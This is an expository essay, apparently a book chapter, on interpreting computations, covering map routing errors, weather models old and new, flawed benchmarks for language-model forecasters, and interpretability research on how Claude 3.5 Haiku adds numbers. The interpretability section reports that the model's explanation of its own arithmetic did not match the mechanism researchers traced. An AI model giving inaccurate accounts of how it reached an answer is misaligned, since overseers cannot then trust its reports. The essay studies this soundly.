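On the night of September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after his car went off a collapsed bridge into a creek. In September 2023, his widow, Alicia Paxson, sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and companies she held responsible for the bridge and the land around it. According to her complaint, he was driving home from their daughter's birthday party through an area he didn't know, and Google Maps directed him over the bridge, which had collapsed nine years earlier. She also alleged that the bridge had no barriers or warning signs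 that night.

The complaint alleges that people had told Google about the bridge. One resident used the map's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that it was out, and two months later received an email saying that Google was reviewing the suggestion. These are one side's claims, and a complaint doesn't prove them. Google expressed sympathy for the family and said that its goal was to provide accurate routes and that it was reviewing the lawsuit.

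If they are accurate, the case has the same structure as the closed road between C and B. Google's program could have found the best path in its graph and still given an impassable route, because one line in the graph stood for a bridge that was no longer there. A proof that the algorithm was correct would not have prevented this.

Most map errors do little harm, because a driver who meets a barrier can turn round and report it, and somebody corrects the map. Thompson argued in the 1980s that people should not leave decisions to automatic systems when the possible situations are too varied to list in advance and the first failure may be too serious to learn from. He was thinking of nuclear missiles and reactors. Route finding usually meets only the first condition, but it meets both when a driver reaches an unmarked gap in the dark. According to the complaint, though, Google didn't need a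 crash to learn of the gap, because the resident had reported it two years earlier.

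## Forecasting the weather

A weather forecast describes a state of the atmosphere that doesn't exist yet, so that state can't affect the machine making the forecast. Nor can any check inside the machine confirm the forecast in the way that multiplying 7 by 13 confirms the factors of 91. People can only wait and compare the forecast with the weather, or study how the machine produced it and ask whether that is a good way to predict weather. Two very different mechanisms now produce forecasts: programs that calculate the motion of the air from the laws of physics, and networks trained on records of past weather.

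### Richardson's impossible pressure rise

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson made the first numerical weather forecast by hand, much of it while he was an ambulance driver in France during the First World War. Easterbrook (2025), in *The Forecast Factory*, estimates that the work took about two years of his spare time. Richardson started from observations made on May 20, 1910, so his calculation was a hindcast, a forecast of weather that had already happened. In the results, which he published in 1922, he calculated that the surface pressure at a point in Bavaria would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, but the measured pressure had hardly changed.

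Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa. Surface pressure comes from the weight of the air overhead, so Richardson's figure meant that the air above every square metre of ground would gain about a tonne and a half. Anyone who knew some meteorology could reject that without checking a barometer. If he had calculated a rise of 5 hPa, he would still have been wrong, but the error could have been found only by checking a barometer.

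In *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, Lynch (2007) describes repeating the forecast with a computer program that followed Richardson's method as closely as possible.

| Calculation | Change in surface pressure over six hours |
|---|---|
| Richardson, by hand | +145.1 hPa |
| Lynch's program, with Richardson's data | +145.4 hPa |
| Lynch's program, with balanced data | −0.9 hPa |

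The program reproduced Richardson's figure almost exactly, so his arithmetic did not cause the error. When Lynch adjusted the starting data and ran the same program, it gave a realistic result, so the main fault was in the data.

The adjustment restored a balance between wind and pressure. Away from the equator, the wind blows mostly along lines of equal pressure instead of straight from high to low, because the Earth's rotation deflects moving air until the deflection nearly cancels the push from the pressure. Richardson's starting winds and pressures lacked this balance. In the equations, such a mismatch sets off large, fast waves, much as jolting a bath makes the water slosh. Richardson worked out how quickly the pressure was changing at one moment and extended that rate over six hours. Because the rate reflected a brief wave, he predicted far too large a change in pressure.

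Richardson's way of calculating pressure also magnified errors in the wind. He added up the air flowing into and out of a column, and these flows almost cancel. If 1,000 units flow in and 999 flow out, one unit stays. An error of one per cent in the inflow changes that to 11 or −9. The meteorologist Max Margules had pointed out this danger in 1904. According to Lynch's *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, Margules concluded that any attempt to forecast the weather was immoral and damaging to a meteorologist's character. Numerical instability, in which errors grow from one time step to the next because the steps are too long, can't have caused the error in Richardson's forecast, although it is a popular explanation. His step was too long, but he took only one, according to a review in American Scientist.

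Richardson called the result "a fairly correct deduction from a somewhat unnatural initial distribution". This is like the closed road example, where the program worked correctly on a graph that didn't match the world. But a weather program represents both how air moves and how it is distributed now, and either representation can be wrong. Lynch could tell these errors apart only because he had a second set of starting data to try.

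### Calculating from the laws of motion

Modern physics-based forecasting still follows Richardson's outline. It begins with an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, which forecasters call an analysis. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains that the centre makes its analysis by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast. The analysis therefore contains an earlier prediction, which helps to fill in places without instruments.

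The analysis divides the atmosphere into cells and gives each one numbers for quantities such as pressure, wind, temperature and humidity. The program then calculates what those numbers will be a short time later. Easterbrook describes the central idea in Richardson's version as calculating the next wind from the differences in pressure between neighbouring cells, and the next pressure from the winds that push air in or out.

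A simple case shows the first of these calculations. Two cells are 100 kilometres apart, and the pressure in the eastern one is 1 hPa (100 pascals) lower. A cubic metre of air near the ground has a mass of about 1.2 kilograms. If we ignore friction and the Earth's rotation, the eastward wind gains

100 ÷ (1.2 × 100,000) × 600 = 0.5 metres per second

in ten minutes, which is 600 seconds. The program does this for every cell, uses the new winds to calculate new pressures, and repeats the cycle until it reaches the time that the forecast is for.

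Without the interpretation, the machine subtracts one stored pattern from another, multiplies the result by a fixed pattern and adds the product to a third stored pattern. Under the interpretation, each of these steps follows Newton's laws, which gives forecasters a reason to believe the output before the weather arrives. If the starting numbers are roughly true and the steps roughly preserve truth, the later numbers should be roughly true. Unlike the steps in Haugeland's algebra, each step of a forecast introduces some error, because real air isn't divided into cells and many clouds are smaller than a cell. The errors also grow, so forecasts get worse with every day ahead.

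A more realistic mechanism doesn't always give a better forecast. In 1950 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first forecasts on an electronic computer, the ENIAC. They used a grid of 19 by 16 points, 736 kilometres apart, and stepped forward one hour at a time. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to run. Charney had simplified the equations so that they couldn't produce the fast waves that had ruined Richardson's result, and the group treated the whole depth of the atmosphere as a single layer. The four forecasts still reasonably resembled the large-scale flow. Researchers then built programs with several layers, which are closer to the real atmosphere, but Lynch reports that the early ones did consistently worse than the single-layer model. When regular computer forecasting began in 1958, forecasters used the single layer.

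### Learning from past weather

Before computers, some forecasters used an index of old weather maps. They looked for a map that resembled the current one and assumed that the same weather would follow. Richardson thought this was hopeless. He argued that astronomers don't predict eclipses by waiting for the planets to repeat an old arrangement, and that forecasters had no more reason to expect to find today's weather in a catalogue.

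Trained weather models have made the past useful again, although they don't look up old maps. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) are both neural networks, which turn input numbers into output numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write the common principle as

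x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ).

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and Δt is usually six hours. M is the network, and θ is its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does.

Training begins with weights that produce useless output. The engineers give the network a past state of the atmosphere and compare its output with the recorded state six hours later. A standard procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats with another example. For the second version of its AIFS ensemble, ECMWF ran 300,000 of these training steps on records from 1979 to 2022, followed by 7,900 on more recent analyses. To make a forecast, the engineers put in the current analysis and feed each output back in as the next input. Slides from ECMWF (2026) show forecasts running in six-hour steps to 240 hours, so a ten-day forecast takes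 40 passes through the network.

People can say that both mechanisms forecast the pressure over Bavaria, but on different grounds. In the physics-based program, the designers gave nearly every intermediate number a meaning, and a meteorologist can check whether a particular line of code expresses the right law. In a trained network, the designers fixed the meaning of the inputs and outputs, but nobody assigned a meaning to the millions of numbers in between.

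A neural network can forecast a negative amount of rain, because the rule that rainfall can't be less than zero is a fact about rain, and nothing in the digits themselves enforces it. ECMWF therefore limits certain outputs so that amounts can't fall below zero and fractions stay within their proper range. In the second version of the ensemble, the limits also reduced the tiny, false amounts of rain that sometimes appeared in the first.

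The trained models also depend on physics-based ones. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that such models mostly train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with a physics-based system, and start their forecasts from an analysis made the same way. Daryl Kleist of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) attributes much of the new models' skill to this training data.

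The dependence became visible in 2026, when ECMWF upgraded its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) and so changed the analysis that feeds AIFS. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some AIFS scores fell, most of all in the Arctic. The network had learned from the old analyses, and the upgrade had, in effect, slightly changed how the same atmosphere was encoded as numbers. Training on a preview of the new analyses recovered some of the loss. ECMWF is also testing a network that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis.

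### How good the forecasts are

AIFS has run operationally alongside the IFS since February 25, 2025, so forecasters can compare the two on the same days. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's medium-range errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower for most variables, at the surface and higher up.

ECMWF also runs an ensemble version of AIFS, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF found that it improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25 per cent, but did worse for temperature at the 100 hPa level, about 16 kilometres up. Second versions of both AIFS systems went into operation on May 12, 2026. They added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover, and ECMWF says the single-forecast version predicts both better than the upgraded IFS does.

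In the United States, NOAA has put its own trained weather models into operation. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3 per cent of the computing that the physics-based system needs, excluding the computing used for training. NOAA estimates that the models may extend the useful range of forecasts by 18 to 24 hours.

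These results show that a machine can forecast ordinary weather very well without any line of code that expresses Newton's laws. It is harder to judge from the same figures whether the machine will do as well in weather unlike anything in its training data, partly because of how people calculate those figures.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry, since that should happen one time in five. To judge such forecasts, people score many of them together. The most common measure for events that either happen or don't is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

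(p − y)²,

averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Say the forecast for Monday is 0.8 and it rains, and the forecast for Tuesday is 0.3 and it stays dry. Monday's score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and Tuesday's is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the average is 0.065. Somebody who always said 0.5 would score 0.25.

The formula rewards honesty. If the real chance of rain is q, a forecaster who says p can expect to score

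q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the weather itself. The other part is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If the real chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 gets an average score of 0.16, while a forecast of 1 gets 0.20.

The Brier score compares p, the forecast probability of rain, with y, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. The machine produces p, but a complete record of its states would not contain y. To get y, people have to agree on what counts as rain, where and between which hours, and then somebody has to read a rain gauge. If they require 0.2 millimetres at the airport and the gauge catches 0.1, y is 0 even though some rain fell.

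The outside evidence used to score global forecasts is often less independent than a rain gauge reading. Instruments don't cover the whole atmosphere, so evaluators often compare a forecast with a later analysis, which comes partly from a physics-based program. The choice of evidence can affect the result. For example, the AIFS ensemble looked clearly weak at 100 hPa when ECMWF compared its forecasts with IFS analyses, but less so when ECMWF compared them with weather balloon measurements.

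An average score can also hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half about events with a 50 per cent chance and half about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who always gives these probabilities scores 0.25 on the even questions and 0.0475 on the rare ones, where lower scores are better. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better on the even questions averages 0.125. Someone who does no better on the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the even questions averages about 0.1. The second person has the better score, although the first would be much more useful to a city that needed warning of a rare disaster.

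### Training without the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues deliberately gave a weather model this kind of hidden weakness. They wanted to know whether a trained network could forecast a tropical cyclone stronger than any in its training data. They call such events "gray swans", meaning physically possible but absent from the record.

The researchers used FourCastNet, a weather model that takes relatively little compute to retrain from scratch. They trained five groups of five networks. The first group learned from all the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. For the second, the researchers removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly meant every sample with a cyclone of Category 3 or higher (stronger storms have lower central pressure). This removed 25 per cent of the data, so a control group learned from a set of the same reduced size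 that kept all the strong cyclones. The last two groups each learned from data without the strong cyclones of a single ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which is about Category 5 strength in ERA5. They ran every network on each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so each group of networks made 5,100 forecasts from a given stage of the storms' development.

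Hurricane Lee, in 2023, illustrates this result. Almost all the forecasts from the full-data and control networks had the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weaken at first, then slowly regain strength, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Forecasters relying on these networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one, with no sign that anything was wrong.

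The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When the researchers started these networks from a storm stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. The control networks were trained on just as little data and did well, so the missing storms caused the failure.

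All these networks scored about the same on ordinary weather, both globally and in the tropics, and they did equally well on weaker cyclones. Anyone who had only the usual scores would have had no reason to prefer one network to another.

The networks trained without strong cyclones from just one basin did better. They forecast that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, so they had learned something from strong cyclones in other oceans. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms with very low pressure from higher latitudes, but these get their energy in a different way and did not help.

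Sun and colleagues expect other trained weather models to share the limitation because they learn in much the same way, but they tested only one model and one kind of extreme. A later paper, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), finds that Pangu-Weather, another trained model, beats physics-based ones on cyclone tracks overall but does worse on rare tracks that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that physics-based models outperform trained ones on record-breaking extremes.

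*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and finds that the operational ones improve on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which has run live since June 2025. Its track forecasts give more than a day of extra warning compared with the best global models, and its intensity forecasts are more accurate than those of a specialised regional model.

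These successes don't contradict Sun and colleagues. The engineers trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a database of cyclones as well as on ordinary weather data, as one would if a network needed examples of strong storms to forecast them. To show that a network can forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on, researchers would have to remove the strongest storms from the training data again, or wait for a storm that breaks the record.

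### Testing a network for physics

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) examined whether Pangu-Weather contains something like the dynamics of the atmosphere or only patterns that keep the average error low. They gave the network artificial situations in which physicists already know what real air would do, instead of trying to read the answer from the weights.

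They first made the atmosphere stand still. If x̄ is the average winter atmosphere and N is the network, one step from x̄ leads to N(x̄), which is slightly different. Hakim and Masanam subtracted this drift at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄].

A forecast that starts from x̄ stays at x̄ indefinitely. The researchers could then disturb one place and watch the effects spread. In real air, a disturbance travels at a limited speed. The training had not imposed this limit, so they expected a local change to affect the whole globe at once. In all four of their experiments, the change spread from its source in a realistic way.

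One experiment comes close to Richardson's problem. It lowered the pressure in one region of the middle atmosphere without a matching change to the wind, so the two were out of balance. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached about 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise. After six hours, it blew nearly along the lines of equal pressure, as balanced wind should, and the low had partly filled in. The timing roughly fits the rate at which the Earth's rotation deflects moving air at that latitude.

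In another experiment, the researchers placed a weak low over the tropical Atlantic. Lows less than about 5 hPa deep did not develop, while deeper ones grew rapidly into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, a low that had previously grown died away. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, so the network responded correctly, even though no part of its code describes condensation. The remaining experiments produced realistic winter storms over the Pacific and realistic waves spreading from a patch of heated tropical air.

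Hakim and Masanam conclude that the network has encoded realistic physics. Their evidence rules out the simplest kind of pattern matching, because the artificial states were smoother than anything in the training data. But they judged the results mainly by their general form and didn't run the same experiments on a physics-based program. They also chose the experiments themselves, and none involved a storm beyond the historical range.

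Sun and colleagues looked at balance too, in real cyclones. Close to the centre of a strong storm, the wind travels in a tight circle, and the balance becomes

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

The left side is the inward push, which depends on gravity g and on how steeply the height Z of a surface of equal pressure rises with distance r from the centre. V on the right side is the wind speed, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The equation holds at every distance in ERA5 storms, but it fails within about 200 kilometres of the centre in FourCastNet's storms, even when the model's training included strong cyclones.

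The networks that forecast the central pressure fairly well still produced winds that didn't fit it. Richardson's unbalanced data led to an absurd forecast because his equations turned the mismatch into a huge change of pressure. FourCastNet has no such equations, and the mismatch can remain in its output without doing obvious harm. The missing balance doesn't explain why some networks failed on the strongest storms, since the successful ones lacked it too.

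Pangu-Weather reproduced one kind of balance in a calm, artificial atmosphere, and FourCastNet missed another in a violent storm, so there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether these networks have learned physics. A forecaster needs to know which regularities a particular network has learned and in what conditions it reproduces them, and each regularity has to be tested separately.

Whether a network's mechanism follows physics matters most when people use the network to explore weather that has never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a trained weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would give Fiona a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US coast in 2012. They found such changes, and the resulting storm's central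 pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest that emergency planners and insurers could use such cases. But nobody can give this storm a Brier score, because there will never be a real outcome to compare it with. Planners would have to rely entirely on evidence that the model's mechanism follows physics in such conditions.

### Language models that forecast events

People also ask language models, which are networks trained on text, for the probability of events such as an election result or a ceasefire. Nobody gives these models equations of motion or a map of the present state. The output is a number such as 0.8, and the Brier score applies to it as it does to a forecast of rain.

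The ideal test would use questions about the future and wait for the answers. Because that can take months or years, researchers often use backtesting instead. They ask about events that have already happened and try to restrict the language model to what people knew at some earlier date. This is difficult because the model may have read about the events. Richardson's hindcast was a backtest without this problem, because his calculation started from the winds at one hour and contained nothing about the barometer six hours later. Sun and colleagues could also be sure that their networks hadn't seen the test storms, since the training data stopped in 2015.

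Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answer can leak. The developers' stated training cutoff is only a rough guide. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, at first gave no date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct day. They admit that the model could have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

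Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. Many forecasting systems look up news articles, and the tester limits the search to articles from before a certain date. But websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages by what has since become important. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began.

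Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals its answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a tester uses that question in 2025 because its answer is already known, the answer must be no, since a yes could not be known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published data set and at least 10 per cent in another.

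A language model can also match human performance by copying. Many test questions come from websites where people bet on events or publish their own forecasts, so a system can find the crowd's current estimate and repeat it. A good result then isn't evidence that the system worked anything out, just as it wasn't in the factoring experiments that started from the factors. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each one improves on it.

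Even a test with no leaks can reward overconfidence. If every question depends on one election with even odds, an honest forecaster answers 0.5 throughout and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty gets a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible score, 1, the other half. The gambler's average of 0.5 is twice as bad, but the gambler still has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster in any single contest. If many systems enter and some are overconfident in different directions, the top-ranked system will probably have won by luck.

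Paleka and colleagues argue that these flaws make claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust, though they don't claim to have shown that the flaws inflated any particular result. They recommend recent questions, several separate test periods and, for the most serious claims, live trials on prediction markets. ForecastBench, a test that includes questions whose answers nobody knows yet, had fewer obvious leaks than the others they examined, but its questions were narrow. Of the 6,402 they counted, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates.

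Weather forecasters have a large advantage in testing their forecasts because they get new outcomes from thousands of places every day, and an error in the forecast for Bavaria is mostly unrelated to an error in the one for Brazil. A single election can settle hundreds of related questions at once, and the next one may be four years away.

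## A language model adding two numbers

As with the trained weather models, nobody assigns meanings to the numbers inside a language model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, try to work out what the numbers mean after training. Addition is useful to study because people already know the right answers and several ways to get them. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one language model adds 36 and 59. The model appears to use a method few people learn at school, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its output described a different one. Their account relies on labels they chose, however, and later work shows that people can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network if they have enough freedom in matching the two.

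### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the text "calc: 36+59=" and looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable.

Researchers found two paths that work at the same time. On one path, the network estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. These labels are rough, which is why 36 and 60 don't add up to 92. On the other path, the network finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

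The network needs both paths to get the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the one closest to 92 is 95, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. This method needs no carry because the estimate already covers both numbers in full, whereas schoolbook addition deals with the ones and the tens separately. If the network works like this, a poor estimate such as 88 would make its answer wrong by ten, giving 85.

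The researchers also asked the language model for the sum in one word, got 95, and then asked how it had reached that answer. The reply was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced this 95 too, and found the same features as before. So the reply describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but apparently not the way the model did it.

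Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The network learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums through a separate process, which produced different steps. Its reply about its own mechanism is an output like any other, and it can be wrong for the same reason that a route program can be wrong about a closed road.

### How the tracing works

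A language model divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. The network changes these numbers layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's list to another's, and a part made of artificial neurons, which works on each list separately. Individual neurons are hard to label because the same neuron is often active for several unrelated things.

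Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a substitute for the neurons (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Each feature's activity is a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's list, set to zero if the sum falls below a threshold. The researchers trained the substitute to reproduce the neurons' output while keeping few features active at once. Roughly a hundred are active for any one token.

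To trace an answer, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. If feature s has activity aₛ, and its connection to feature t has weight wₛₜ, then it contributes aₛ × wₛₜ. The total input to t is

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ,

where the sum covers everything earlier that feeds into t. The researchers work back from the output, drop the minor contributions and group features with related labels by hand. This leaves a diagram with a few boxes and arrows.

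The diagram describes the substitute, which may work differently from the original network. In an 18-layer test network, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that the original got right without being very sure. For a particular prompt, the researchers copy the original's attention patterns and add error terms, which are numbers that make the outputs match exactly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this built-in match doesn't guarantee that the substitute uses the same mechanism as the original.

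The diagram's error terms have no labels, and it shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why. Dropping the minor contributions typically removes nine-tenths of the items in the diagram and a fifth of the behaviour it explains. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that they published the successes, and that even these show only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms. The diagram is therefore good evidence that the two paths exist but weaker evidence that there is no third, and the absence of a carrying step from it doesn't prove that the network never carries.

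### Three descriptions of one sum

People can describe what happened when the language model answered 95 in three ways.

| Description | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The language model adds 36 and 59 | The output, and a knowledge of arithmetic |
| The labelled features | The feature for "6 plus 9" activates the feature for "ends in 5" | Traces and experiments, and somebody's choice of labels |
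| The bare numbers | One number is 2.1; multiplied by 0.8, it adds 1.68 to another (invented figures) | The contents of the computer's memory |

The description of the task is interpreted. The description in terms of bare numbers is uninterpreted, at least as far as addition is concerned, because those numbers don't stand for anything in the sum. (The numbers are themselves people's interpretation of voltages in the chips.) The description in labelled features is also interpreted, because without the labels it would describe only one number raising another, not addition. It is easily mistaken for an uninterpreted one because it is about causes and effects inside the network.

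The researchers label a feature by looking at when it is active. For addition, they ran the network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity. A feature for sums near 92 would appear on this plot as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits as a regular grid of points. They also look at ordinary text. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period had started at minute 6, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the network predicted an end at minute 45. A label based only on the 10,000 sums might have been too narrow for this feature.

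The labels are more than the researchers' opinion, because they imply predictions that an experimenter can test by intervening on the features. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995, the year of the volume. When the researchers suppressed this feature and put in the one for "9 plus 9", the output changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 is 18. If the features had been for multiplication, the new last digit would have been 1, since 9 × 9 is 81.

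This strongly supports the label. It is like the successful recoding in Haugeland's puzzle, which let people predict the next token when the shapes alone did not. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. But the test doesn't make the description uninterpreted. In the experiment itself, the researchers lower one number, raise another and get a different string of digits. People still have to read the strings as years and the change as a different sum.

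Interventions also have limits as tests. The researchers hold activity fixed up to a certain layer. Some of the effects they measure there agree with the diagram automatically, so they give most weight to changes in the final output. In other experiments, they had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and some predictions failed. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to stop the language model from saying which sport Michael Jordan plays.

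A label can also describe one role of a feature and miss another. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for "4 + 5" push the network towards the output 9. Because a multiplication is still to come, they also activate other features that use the 9 to reach 27. The label "the answer is 9" would cover only the first role.

### When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

The *Polymer* experiment tests a label for one feature. To test a whole algorithm, researchers first have to define what it means for a network to carry one out. The theory of causal abstraction provides a definition. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z.

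The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, and then adds z. Call the algorithm A and its partial sum S. Call the network N, and the place where it is supposed to hold the partial sum L. Now run both on the input (1, 2, 3), but halfway through, replace the partial sum with the one from (4, 5, 6). The algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. If L holds the partial sum, the network should also output 12, although neither input adds up to that. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. The hypothesis passes if, for all inputs a and b,

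N(a, with L taken from b) = A(a, with S taken from b).

A tester would do the same for the place that holds z. The equation extends the earlier one for computing a function under an interpretation, I(M(x)) = f(I(x)), which compares only the final results. Swaps also test the intermediate steps, so they can distinguish between two algorithms that always give the same answer, which the earlier equation can't do. Few real networks pass for every pair of inputs, so researchers report the share of pairs that pass, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this share as a measure of how closely the algorithm fits the network.

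The choice of inputs matters. With (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), an algorithm that first added y and z would also give 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 is 12. So would one that first added x and z. Each number in the second input is 3 more than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds 6. Swapping between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 6, 9) tells the algorithms apart:

| What the algorithm adds first | Result after the swap |
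|---|---|
| x and y | 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 |
| y and z | 1 + 6 + 9 = 16 |
| x and z | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| all three at once | 4 + 6 + 9 = 19 |

Even so, a network can pass the test for every pair of inputs without storing a sum in L. Suppose it keeps x, y and z in three separate places until the last layer adds them. If a tester treats the places for x and y together as L, the swap will replace 1 and 2 with 4 and 6, and the network will output 13, as predicted. To show that L holds a sum instead of two numbers, the tester also has to swap smaller parts of L. If one of these swaps gives 4 + 2 + 3, or 9, then the network still stores x separately.

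Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested for the separate numbers as well as the partial sums. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. A network may spread one quantity over many neurons, so they used distributed alignment search, which rotates the axes used to measure a layer's state and swaps values along some of the new axes. Training selects the rotation that makes the network's outputs after the swaps agree best with the algorithm's.

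Up to the fourth layer, the researchers could swap x, y and z separately. By the eleventh, they could swap only the complete sum. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted all the inputs. The sum x + y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and so has x, but not z, when it processes y. The algorithm that adds all three numbers at once fitted perfectly in every layer, even the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. Pîslar and colleagues call this fit trivial. If the tester replaces everything that affects the output, the network must give the other input's answer.

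They suggest that the network takes different steps for different inputs, and they combine several algorithms, using each for the inputs it fits. They assign the remaining inputs to the trivial algorithm. A researcher who requires greater accuracy therefore gets an explanation that covers fewer inputs.

A hypothesis can also fail for a whole network. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with complicated combinations of "every", "some" and "not". One network got 88 per cent right, and its internal states partly matched a logical algorithm for the task. The other got 46 per cent right, and its states showed no such match. Researchers still apply the approach to arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to the language model Llama and finds that the model uses base-ten addition to reason about cyclic concepts,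 such as the days of the week.

### When the mapping does the adding

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which are linear, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as people like, any algorithm fits any network. The proof makes five assumptions:

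1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. In every layer, different inputs put the network in different states.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network already gives the right answers.

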